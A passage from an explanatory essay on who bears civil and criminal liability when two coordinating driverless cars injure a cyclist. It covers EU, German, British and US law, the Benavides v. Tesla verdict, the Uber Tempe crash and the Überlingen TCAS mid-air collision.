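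The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. A court can also presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

The Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts presume that a breach of a duty of care led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A cyclist who wants to sue a robotaxi operator for carelessness in the EU therefore depends on national rules of proof. The withdrawal matters less in Germany, where she can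 claim against the keeper without proving carelessness.

### State law in the United States

The United States has no national equivalent of the British or German rule. Each state has its own law of negligence and product liability, and in most states the cyclist would have to prove carelessness or a defect. If she was partly at fault, for example because she rode without lights, most states would reduce her compensation, but in a few, such as Alabama and Maryland, even slight fault can defeat a negligence claim entirely.

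Insurance rules make it more likely that there will be money to collect. California, for example, requires the manufacturer of an autonomous vehicle to show that it can pay judgments of up to $5 million. This requirement does not make the manufacturer liable, so the cyclist still has to win her case.

The House of Representatives passed a bill setting national safety rules, the SELF DRIVE Act, in 2017, but the Senate did not. House members introduced a new version in early 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require makers to prepare a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that their driving system is safe, and would restrict the states' power to set their own performance rules.

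Rules like these would not automatically decide the cyclist's claim. Under existing federal law, complying with a motor vehicle safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law. N could use its safety case as evidence that it took care, but if the safety case failed to consider cyclists on shoulders, it might help the cyclist's claim more than N's defense.

### The Benavides verdict

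A large American verdict against Tesla shows how a jury can divide fault between a driver and a carmaker. The case concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road, so it is not a precedent for driverless cars.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides and severely injured Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

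In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The first two sums total about $42.6 million, which is Tesla's 33 per cent share of the $129 million in losses that the jury found.

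McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had reportedly refused to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla argued that it should not be blamed for a distracted driver. The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee but found that Autopilot's design and release had helped make his inattention possible.

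Punitive damages are what a defendant pays on top of compensation, to punish and deter. They made up more than four fifths of this verdict. Most legal systems keep paying the injured separate from punishing the wrongdoer, but punitive damages do both, because the injured receive a sum that reflects how badly the company behaved. German courts do not award them, and English courts do so only in narrow circumstances.

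Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, which supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general also wants the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's $42.6 million in compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

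The split cannot be applied directly to A and B, because McGee took two thirds of the fault for failing in his duty to watch the road, and nobody in A or B had that duty. A jury would have to divide the fault among the companies and perhaps the cyclist, or find that none of them was at fault. The reasoning about foreseeable behaviour is the part of Benavides most likely to matter. Just as Tesla could expect some drivers to stop paying attention, N can expect some shoulders to have people on them.

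### The safety driver in Tempe

Criminal courts have so far found it easier to punish a person in the car than the company that built it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and after each change it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the system finally recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because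 Uber wanted to avoid unnecessary hard stops. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its safety drivers among the contributing factors.

In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

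The result resembles the "moral crumple zone" that Porter and colleagues describe, although Vasquez was not blameless. Her job was to watch the road, and 5.6 seconds would often have been enough to brake. But no one at Uber was charged for deciding how the system would treat pedestrians or for leaving one person to guard against its mistakes.

The same approach would give a prosecutor very little basis for charges in the case of A and B, because neither car had a safety driver and no occupant could have stopped the manoeuvre. If someone had died, an American prosecutor seeking to convict an engineer of a crime such as negligent homicide would generally have to prove that the engineer's own conduct was a gross departure from reasonable care. Ordinary carelessness, which is enough for compensation, is usually not enough for this offence.

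### The British user's immunity

Once the relevant part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is in force, the person in the driving seat will normally not commit an offence because of how the car drives itself. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge, meaning someone who is in a position to control an authorised vehicle but is not controlling it while its automation feature is engaged.

If B's owner had been sitting in the driving seat, the owner could therefore not be convicted of careless driving for B's move onto the shoulder. The protection continues after the owner takes over if the offence results from something the car did earlier and the owner then drives as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect. Without this extension, a user who took back control could be prosecuted for the consequences of the car's earlier actions.

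The immunity ends if the car has prompted the user to take control and the time allowed has run out, unless the car then fails to deal safely with the lack of a response. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user walks away from the car. Nor does it protect a user who has tampered with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it is not authorised to. If the car was obviously in a dangerous state when the user switched the feature on, the user commits a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if somebody dies.

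The immunity does not cover a privately owned car with nobody in a position to drive it. Such a car may use the road only if a licensed operator oversees the journey. If B's owner had sent it out empty without such an operator, the owner could face up to two years in prison, or up to five if the car seriously injured somebody. The owner would have a defence if they could not reasonably have known that no licensed operator was overseeing the journey.

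The immunity applies only to offences. The cyclist could still sue an owner whose carelessness contributed to her injury, and the insurer-first rule would still apply.

### Penalties for companies

The British Act makes a company, rather than the driver, answerable to the government for each authorised vehicle. This company, probably the maker or the software developer, must ensure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government can order the company to correct the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty. Regulations will set the maximum penalty and may link it to the company's turnover.

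A traffic infraction is anything the car does that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a human were in control. B's manoeuvre might be an infraction if a careful human would not have driven onto that shoulder. A braked in its own lane, which is no offence, and no traffic rule for human drivers covers proposing escape routes by radio. The government could therefore find it easier to penalise N than M, even if M's proposal contributed just as much. To penalise M, it would need to show that M had broken a condition of its authorisation. Ministers could choose to include a rule on coordinated manoeuvres among those conditions.

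The heaviest sentences for people inside these companies are for offences involving safety information. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds such information when it has a duty to provide it. An individual can be imprisoned for up to five years, and a company can be fined. Suppose N's cars had hit dummies on partly hidden shoulders in tests, and N left those results out of a required report. If B then seriously injured the cyclist in the same way, N would commit an aggravated offence, which carries a maximum of 14 years in prison for an individual.

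As worded, the aggravated offence requires only that the vehicle was "involved" in the incident, so M could also commit it in relation to car A. Senior managers who consent to or connive in the withholding of information also commit the basic offence. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

Most of these powers are not yet in force. The permit scheme for passenger services has started, but without the section on civil sanctions for breaking its rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

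An American case shows why lawmakers might focus on the information companies give regulators. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. In November 2024, the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. Because the charge concerned the report, prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had committed a crime in programming the car.

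California police previously could not easily ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because the ticket needed a person to receive it. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to cite. Since July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's motor vehicle department.

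The notice gives the department a record it can use to restrict or take other action against a company's permit, but it is not a fine. An officer must first identify a breach of a traffic rule. If B crossed a solid line to reach the shoulder, N might receive a notice, but M would not, because an officer at the roadside could not see that A had proposed the manoeuvre.

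## Dividing liability among the companies behind the cars

Whoever compensates the cyclist will usually want some of the money back. In Britain or Germany the payer would probably be B's insurer, and in the United States it might be N, after losing a lawsuit. The resulting dispute determines which companies bear the cost of the manoeuvre and therefore have a financial reason to change their software.

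### Who might have to contribute

| Possible contributor | What it might have done wrong | Main difficulty in making it pay |
|---|---|---|
| N, maker of B | Let B accept a shoulder it could not fully see | N will point to A's proposal |
| M, maker of A | Let A propose that shoulder | A never touched the cyclist |
| Operator of A | Neglected maintenance or an update | Good maintenance does not cure a bad design |
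| Owner of B | The same | The owner had no say in the manoeuvre |
| Supplier of a radio unit | Sold a unit that delayed messages | The unit may have met the carmaker's specification |
| Network or roadside operator | Passed on late or wrong data | A public body may be immune |
| Body that wrote the protocol | Left open which car checks the shoulder | It makes no product and may be unable to enforce its standard |
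| Body that certifies message signatures | Failed to withdraw a faulty device's certificate | A valid signature does not guarantee an accurate position |

Some of these companies have contracts that already divide liability between them. *A Survey of Legal Issues* (Crane, Logue and Pilz, 2017) explains that carmakers have traditionally required their suppliers to reimburse them for the cost of defective parts. M can therefore seek reimbursement under its contract with its radio supplier. M probably has no contract with N, because their cars only meet on the road, so the general law has to divide the cost between them.

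### Three parties, one of them insolvent

Most American states use comparative fault, in which a court or jury assigns each party a percentage of responsibility. The percentages reflect both how badly each party behaved and how strongly its conduct contributed to the injury, so they may differ from the Shapley shares, which are calculated from causes alone.

The rule for multiple liable parties determines whether the percentages limit what the injured person can claim from each one. Joint and several liability lets the injured person claim the whole sum from any one party. That party can then demand contribution from the others, meaning repayment of whatever it paid beyond its own share. Under proportional liability, which American lawyers call several liability, each party owes the injured person only its own percentage.

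The difference matters most when somebody cannot pay. Suppose the cyclist's loss is 1,000,000, and a court assigns 50 per cent to N, 30 per cent to M and 20 per cent to the supplier of A's radio unit, which is insolvent. Once N and M have settled accounts with each other, the results are:

| Rule | Cyclist receives | N bears | M bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, if she claims from M | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
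| Joint and several, with the missing share reallocated | 1,000,000 | 625,000 | 375,000 |
| Purely proportional | 800,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Joint only for parties with at least 40 per cent | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| Joint only for financial losses, with reallocation | 920,000 | 575,000 | 345,000 |

In the first row, M pays everything and recovers N's 500,000, but it cannot recover the supplier's 200,000. Reallocation divides that 200,000 between N and M in the ratio 5 to 3. The last row assumes that 600,000 of the loss is financial, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and the rest is pain and similar harm.

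If N were the insolvent party, pure joint liability could make M pay 800,000 for 30 per cent of the fault. Proportional liability would leave the cyclist with half her loss. Crane and colleagues note that each pure rule puts the whole risk of insolvency on one side, which is why many states have mixed them. The companies behind coordinated cars seem better placed than the cyclist to carry that risk, because they can require proof of insurance before their cars accept another make's proposals, while she cannot choose which cars negotiate near her.

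An "agreement" between A and B does not by itself make M and N jointly liable. Whatever a state's usual rule, American law holds people who act in concert jointly liable if they share a wrongful plan or knowingly help with each other's wrongdoing. Crane and colleagues think this is unlikely to apply to makers of connected cars.

An early settlement can also change the result. If M settles with the cyclist for 200,000, some states subtract that amount and leave the others owing 800,000. Other states subtract M's 30 per cent share, which leaves 700,000. Under the second method, the cyclist bears the loss if she settles for less than M's share.

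### The actual rules

The new EU product liability directive makes businesses that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. It covers makers of products and components, providers of related digital services and, in some cases, importers and distributors (Council of the European Union, 2024). The cyclist could claim her whole loss from either M or N if both cars were defective and both defects contributed to it. The business that paid could then claim against the others under national law, according to the European Parliament's summary. The directive has no common formula for dividing the sum, so the shares could differ between member states.

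There is an exception for small software companies. If M bought a defective program from one and agreed by contract not to seek repayment, M cannot recover the money from that company. This protects a small supplier from a claim that could bankrupt it and gives M a reason to test the program before installing it.

These rules normally do not cover the fleet operator or B's owner, because they did not make or supply the cars. Germany divides costs between vehicle keepers under section 17 of its Road Traffic Act. Courts look at the circumstances, above all how much each vehicle contributed to the damage. If B's insurer paid €1,000,000 and a court put A's share at 40 per cent, A's side would owe €400,000.

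A German keeper can avoid contributing by proving that the accident was unavoidable even with the greatest possible care. This defence is not available if a defect in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment caused the accident. A keeper whose car's sensor or radio failed would therefore find it hard to use, even if they had maintained the car perfectly.

In Britain, the insurer pays first, but anyone else responsible for the accident remains liable under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. Under section 5, anyone else who is liable to the injured party is also liable to the insurer. The insurer can claim from them only after a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed the sum it owes, and it then has two years to do so. If it recovers more than it owed the injured party, it must give them the difference.

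Section 5 works well when B's insurer claims from N over a defect in B. It is less clear when A's insurer is also liable, because the section puts the other party under "the same liability" and has no formula for splitting it. Read literally, this wording would let B's insurer demand the whole sum from A's insurer. Section 6 prevents B's insurer from using the ordinary contribution statute against the same party, though that statute requires courts to set a just and equitable share. A court would have to decide whether Parliament intended to let the insurer that pays first pass on the whole sum.

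American states differ widely. In 2020 the law firm Clausen Miller's *Apportionment of Liability in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* (2020) found that no state had a specific rule for dividing liability for automated vehicles. Eight states had addressed the subject, but only by referring courts to existing law. Crane and colleagues describe three approaches to existing law:

- **California** generally makes parties jointly liable for financial losses and proportionally liable for the rest. Strict product liability remains fully joint, but in *Arena v. Owens-Corning* (1998) an appeal court allowed a division of non-financial losses where several makers' products had contributed. M could cite that case, since A and B are separate products.
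- **Michigan** uses proportional liability for nearly all injury claims. The cyclist would bear the insolvent supplier's 200,000.
- **New York** makes parties jointly liable for financial losses, but for other losses usually only if their share exceeds 50 per cent. People liable for owning or operating a motor vehicle do not benefit from that limit, so it could protect M but not the company that runs A as a taxi.

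Volvo, Mercedes and Google said in 2015 that they would accept liability for crashes caused by their self-driving cars. According to Clausen Miller, such statements largely repeat what product law already requires. They would also do little to resolve a dispute in which M and N each accept liability for their own car's faults but blame the other's car for the crash.

### Networks, standards bodies and certifiers

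In 2014, NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, argued that joining a V2X network would create little new liability for carmakers. The planned system only issued warnings, so a driver who failed to avoid a crash would remain responsible. Crane and colleagues point out that this reasoning is weaker when the car drives itself. In our case, nobody was driving, and B's program acted directly on the message.

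If a roadside unit contributed to the crash, its operator's legal status affects how much the other parties owe. American public bodies are often immune from claims over some of their decisions. Under joint liability, the other parties then cover the whole loss, but under proportional liability a court may assign the immune body a share, which the cyclist then has to bear.

American courts generally do not apply strict product liability to a standards body, because it makes no cars, but they have sometimes found such bodies negligent. The National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, published minimum standards for pools with diving boards. It had commissioned a study showing that one permitted combination of pool and board was unsafe, but ignored the result and warned nobody. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington appeal court upheld an $11 million award to an injured diver,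 including $6.6 million against the institute, which went bankrupt.

Other courts dismissed claims against the same institute because it could not force pool builders to follow its standards. In a case about blood screening, New Jersey's highest court considered whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the standards body dominated its industry, whether it had sought that role, and whether it had a financial interest in keeping it.

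A V2X standards committee could meet several of these conditions if cars could communicate only through its protocol. The claim against it would be strongest if its members knew that two makes might each leave the shoulder check to the other, and published the protocol without a warning. It would be much weaker if they had in good faith failed to foresee a rare combination. Courts also worry that heavy liability would discourage volunteers from writing safety standards, which might leave each maker with its own incompatible protocol.

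Certifiers are more exposed to liability because they approve a particular product, and people may rely on that approval. A signature certificate shows only that a message came unaltered from an enrolled device. If A's radio had a valid certificate but reported the wrong position, the certifier would have a good defense. Its defense would be weaker if other cars had reported the device as faulty for weeks and it had not withdrawn the certificate.

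### A message that arrives late

Suppose A sends its proposal on time, but B receives it 0.4 seconds late, when the shoulder is the only way left to avoid A. B's insurer has paid the cyclist and seeks reimbursement from M. The insurer has to prove that B would have chosen a different manoeuvre if the message had arrived on time, and that M is legally responsible for the delay.

A's log would normally record when the message left, and B's log when it arrived, but neither would show where the delay occurred. If the radio channel was crowded, M can reply that every designer should expect late messages, and ask why N's program acted on an old one. If A's radio unit held the message in a queue, M is liable for the unit as part of its car. M could then claim from the supplier. Under the EU directive, the supplier has a defence if it proves that M's design or instructions caused the defect.

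In the EU, an insurer that takes over the cyclist's claim can also use the directive's rules on evidence, including the presumption of a defect if M withholds relevant logs. These rules are for people claiming compensation, so if N has paid and wants contribution from M in its own right, it may have to rely on national procedure to get the same logs.

### A promise to brake that was not kept

Suppose A confirms that it will brake and then does not. To recover contribution from M, N would have to prove that A sent the confirmation, that A failed to brake as stated, that B reasonably relied on the confirmation, and that A's failure contributed to the injury.

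The last point may defeat the claim. If B would have reached the same part of the shoulder at the same moment even if A had braked properly, the cyclist would have been hit anyway. A's failure to brake as agreed would have made no difference, although its original proposal might have. N would have a better case if B had to travel further along the shoulder because A was still moving, and hit the cyclist on that extra stretch.

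The "promise" to brake is unlikely to count as a contract between M and N. In the United States, N could instead rely on the rule used against the pool institute. Under that rule, someone who undertakes a task that protects others must take reasonable care if others rely on it. M might reply that ice made braking impossible. N would then ask whether A had detected the ice before it sent the "promise". If A's brakes were worn, attention would shift to the operator, who was responsible for maintaining the car.

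### Two compliant systems that fail together

The hardest claim to prove is that both programs followed the protocol but neither checked the shoulder. Following a voluntary standard helps show that a company took care, but does not prove it. The EU directive provides a defence only where complying with legal requirements caused the defect, and a protocol that leaves open whether to check the shoulder does not force M to skip the check.

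In an American negligence claim, a court might use the test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which Gurney (2016), in *Crashing into the Unknown*, applies to driverless cars. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost is lower than the expected loss:

$$B < P \times L$$

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of injury without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose the check costs each maker 20,000 a year, and without any check the combination has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000,000. The expected annual loss, *PL*, is 100,000, so the check is worthwhile.

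But if M assumes that N's cars always check, M's check appears to prevent nothing and *P* is close to zero. N can reason the same way about M. The claimant therefore has to show that these assumptions were unjustified, for example because M never asked N or tested the two makes together. If neither company had a good reason for its assumption, an equal split would be easy to defend, since either check would have protected the cyclist.

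### Whether a program can plead an emergency

Courts in many American states are lenient towards a driver who makes a poor choice in a sudden emergency. The driver had no time to consider the alternatives, so a choice that looks unwise later is not necessarily negligent. This rule does not protect a driver whose own carelessness created the emergency, and some states have restricted or abolished it.

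Gurney thinks the leniency given to human drivers in a sudden emergency might also protect the maker of a driverless car. In his example, a car full of students pulls out to overtake a school bus on a bridge and heads straight for a driverless car. The driverless car steers into the bus. It did not create the danger and had very little time to react, so its maker could ask for that leniency.

The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Gurney quotes, gives the main reason to refuse. Programmers and carmakers decide how a car will respond without urgent time pressure. They can compare options, run simulations and ask for advice, so people can expect better decisions from them than from a startled driver.

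Lin's objection seems right about the rule the car follows, since N had months to decide whether its cars may use a shoulder they cannot fully see. It is less convincing about the information available on the road, because earlier work could not give B's sensors more time to identify an object that appeared a moment before impact. But the ordinary tests for negligence and defective design can already allow for that limit, because they depend on what a reasonable design could have done with the data and time available. N therefore does not need a special emergency defence.

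N would also have to explain why the cars were about to collide. If B had been following too closely, or A had pulled out carelessly, the company behind that car could not rely on an emergency that its own product had created.

Necessity is a different argument, in which the defendant admits breaking a rule but says that doing so avoided a greater evil. Gurney thinks necessity is a good defense to a traffic charge if a car crosses into the opposite lane to avoid a child. N could make the same argument if B crossed a solid line to avoid a serious collision.

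Necessity is a much weaker defence when someone is seriously injured or killed. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a boy so that they and a third man could survive. Gurney nevertheless opposes criminal charges against makers for choices that a crash program makes, partly because the programmer does not know who will be hurt, or when. Because the program is written before the crash, the maker cannot claim that it had no time to think, but it is also hard to prove that anybody intended to hurt the particular victim.

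A party that acts out of necessity may also still have to pay for the harm it causes. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged it. Minnesota's highest court accepted that keeping the ship there was prudent, but made its owner pay for the damage. The case concerned property, and courts have not settled how far the principle extends to injuries. The reasoning still fits the cyclist's case well, because the cars' occupants escaped a collision and she was harmed instead.

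### Proposals that would avoid the dispute

In 2019, the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a system they called manufacturer enterprise responsibility. Once highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles, their makers would finance a fund that compensated people for bodily injuries arising from the vehicles' operation. Claimants would not need to prove a defect, and the fund would largely replace lawsuits over those injuries.

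The cyclist could then be paid without anybody deciding whether M or N was liable, but somebody would still have to set each maker's contribution. If contributions depend on fleet size, a careful company subsidises a careless one. If they depend on crash records, somebody has to decide whether this injury belongs on M's record, N's or both. A maker-funded scheme could also leave a roadside operator or standards body with little financial reason to correct its own mistakes.

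A broader fund could cover accidents of every kind. New Zealand has had one since 1974, which pays for treatment and part of lost earnings regardless of fault, and people generally cannot sue for compensation for the injuries it covers. With such a fund, the cyclist would not need to understand V2X. But she might receive less than she would from a successful lawsuit, and without a lawsuit M and N might never have to disclose why their programs failed together. The EU directive permits a narrower fund, for victims who cannot get compensation because the liable businesses are insolvent or no longer exist. That fund would pay the missing 200,000, and the other companies would still pay their shares.

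William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, would apply existing negligence law to a "computer driver". A court would ask whether the car drove as carefully as a competent human should. If it did not, the manufacturer would be liable. The injured person could base a claim on how the car behaved and would not need experts to find a defect in its code.

Comparing a computer driver with a human one would work well if B ran a red light. The comparison is harder to apply to a negotiation that lasts a fraction of a second, because no human driver has ever conducted one. It might also excuse a car that failed to use its better sensors. Even if the court found both computer drivers careless, it would still have to divide the cost between M and N.

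Insurers could avoid much of that work by agreeing on fixed shares in advance. Under such agreements, German liability insurers already reimburse social insurers an agreed percentage of many claims without examining fault each time. M's and N's insurers could split the cost of every failed coordinated manoeuvre equally. If their cars met often enough, overpayments in some cases would roughly balance underpayments in others. But an equal split would give N half the benefit of any safety improvement M paid for, and neither insurer would have much reason to find out which program had made the mistake.

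## What aviation shows about machines that coordinate an escape

No court has yet heard a case in which two driverless cars agreed on a manoeuvre and somebody was hurt. But airliners have coordinated escapes by radio for more than thirty years. In 2002, two aircraft equipped to do this collided over Germany, and investigators and courts in several countries examined who was responsible.

When two aircraft are on a collision course, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. The United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993, and European states since 2000. It works independently of air traffic controllers and is a last resort when they have failed to keep aircraft apart.

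### How two aircraft settle who climbs

TCAS uses transponders, the radio devices with which aircraft answer ground radar. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the exchange in its booklet on version 7.1 of the system:

1. Each TCAS unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply usually contains the altitude. The unit divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate how long the aircraft have until they are closest.
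2. When that time falls below a threshold, the unit models two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending. It assumes that the pilot will react within five seconds. It selects the path that leaves more vertical distance, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if the alternative is safe enough.
3. The unit sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same direction. If it has selected a climb, the other unit may only select a descent. A unit that receives such a message before it has made its own selection normally has to take the opposite direction.
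4. If both units make their selection at the same moment, they may pick the same direction. The unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a unique identification number, then reverses its selection.

The second aircraft cannot refuse or propose an alternative, so the exchange is closer to intent-sharing between cars than to a negotiated agreement. The tie-break is arbitrary, but this does little harm because climbing and descending are usually about equally safe. A rule that sent the car with the higher serial number onto the shoulder would be much harder to defend, because it would disadvantage the same cars every time and ignore who might be on the shoulder.

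According to the FAA, safety studies found that TCAS cuts near-collisions by more than 90% but also causes a few that would not otherwise have happened.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 of Bashkirian Airlines was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers, most of them schoolchildren. A DHL Boeing 757 was carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, in German airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled from Zurich. The official German account, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute:

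| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts to tell the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb just as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
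| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb, but the aircraft keeps descending | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 69 in the Tupolev and two in the Boeing.

TCAS worked as its designers intended. When it advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. They would close that distance in about 36 seconds, near the system's 35-second threshold at that height. The Boeing was slightly lower, so its unit selected the descent. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed the advice.

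In the Tupolev, a pilot with no official role on that flight pointed out twice that TCAS was advising a climb. "He is guiding us down," the captain answered the first time, meaning the controller. The controller had no automatic access to the TCAS advice. He was working alone while his colleague rested, switching between two screens and two radio frequencies to deal with a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alarm and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried to phone him, but could not get through.

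The BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advice. It also blamed Skyguide's management, which had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years, and the poor integration of TCAS into aviation's rules.

Those rules contradicted one another. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) required pilots to avoid manoeuvres opposite to TCAS advice, while another let them exercise their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS. The crew therefore followed one part of the manual and broke another when it obeyed the controller. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, yet instructed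 pilots to follow it when the two conflicted.

TCAS could also have swapped the two instructions during the manoeuvre, telling the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb. But the version on both aircraft did this only if, among other conditions, they were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers had made reversals difficult because frequent changes would have undermined pilots' trust. The aircraft were descending together and were less than 100 feet apart near the end, so TCAS did not reverse the instructions. Engineers had developed a modification, CP 112, before the accident. Eurocontrol calculated that it would have triggered a reversal and separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new instruction.

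Fire and impact destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but investigators recovered much of its data from the Tupolev's unit, which had stored information about the other aircraft. Cars that coordinate could keep similar records of each other.

### Who answered for it

German law bars the BFU from assigning blame or liability, so its list of causes did not decide who should pay or face punishment. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

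The controller, Peter Nielsen, never stood trial. In February 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the crash killed him. In September 2007, a Swiss court in Bülach convicted four other Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four more. The court gave three managers 12-month suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth person 13,500 Swiss francs.

This differs from the Tempe case, in which prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver but not the company. One likely reason is that a court could easily understand the failure at Skyguide, where managers knew that one person was doing several jobs at night and let the practice continue. A prosecutor would need similarly clear evidence against somebody at M or N.

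The German state's liability depended on who was legally in charge of the airspace. Skyguide controlled it under letters of agreement between the two countries' air traffic services. In July 2006, the regional court in Konstanz ruled that these letters had not validly transferred a state responsibility, and held Germany liable to Bashkirian Airlines for Skyguide's errors. The government appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 before the appeal court ruled. A public authority that hires a company to run roadside units could face a similar claim if it has not properly established who is responsible for them.

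Some of the Russian families sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American manufacturers of the TCAS units. American courts sent the case to Spain, the Tupolev's destination. A Barcelona court gave judgment in March 2010, and the dispute then reached Spain's highest court. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015) upheld the manufacturers' liability despite two defences that M and N would probably raise as well. The first was that the product complied with aviation rules and needed official approval, and the second was that air traffic control had also caused the accident.

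That result is uncomfortable for a company that must build its product to a common standard. A TCAS maker cannot simply introduce its own reversal logic, because the units on two aircraft have to work together. But it can write a clear manual and press for a correction once it learns of a weakness. The same would apply to M and N if a compulsory protocol for cars proved unsafe.

### Changes to the rule and the software

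In October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so was too dangerous. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre. That rule already existed in 2002, but it did not help at Überlingen because the controller never heard the Boeing crew's report.

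The software took much longer. Version 7.1 detects a "vertical chase", in which two aircraft climb or descend together because one pilot is not following the advice, and can then reverse the instructions. The FAA says the change responded to Überlingen and to a near-collision in Japan in 2001, in which a pilot also manoeuvred against TCAS. The American standards body RTCA published the new version in June 2008, and a European regulation gave existing aircraft until December 2015 to adopt it. Pilots needed no new procedure for the improved reversals, which *TCAS II version 7.1* describes as "transparent to flight crews".

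Version 7.1 also replaced the unclear instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off." Some pilots had responded to the old instruction by climbing or descending faster, when they should have climbed or descended more slowly.

### How far the comparison holds for cars

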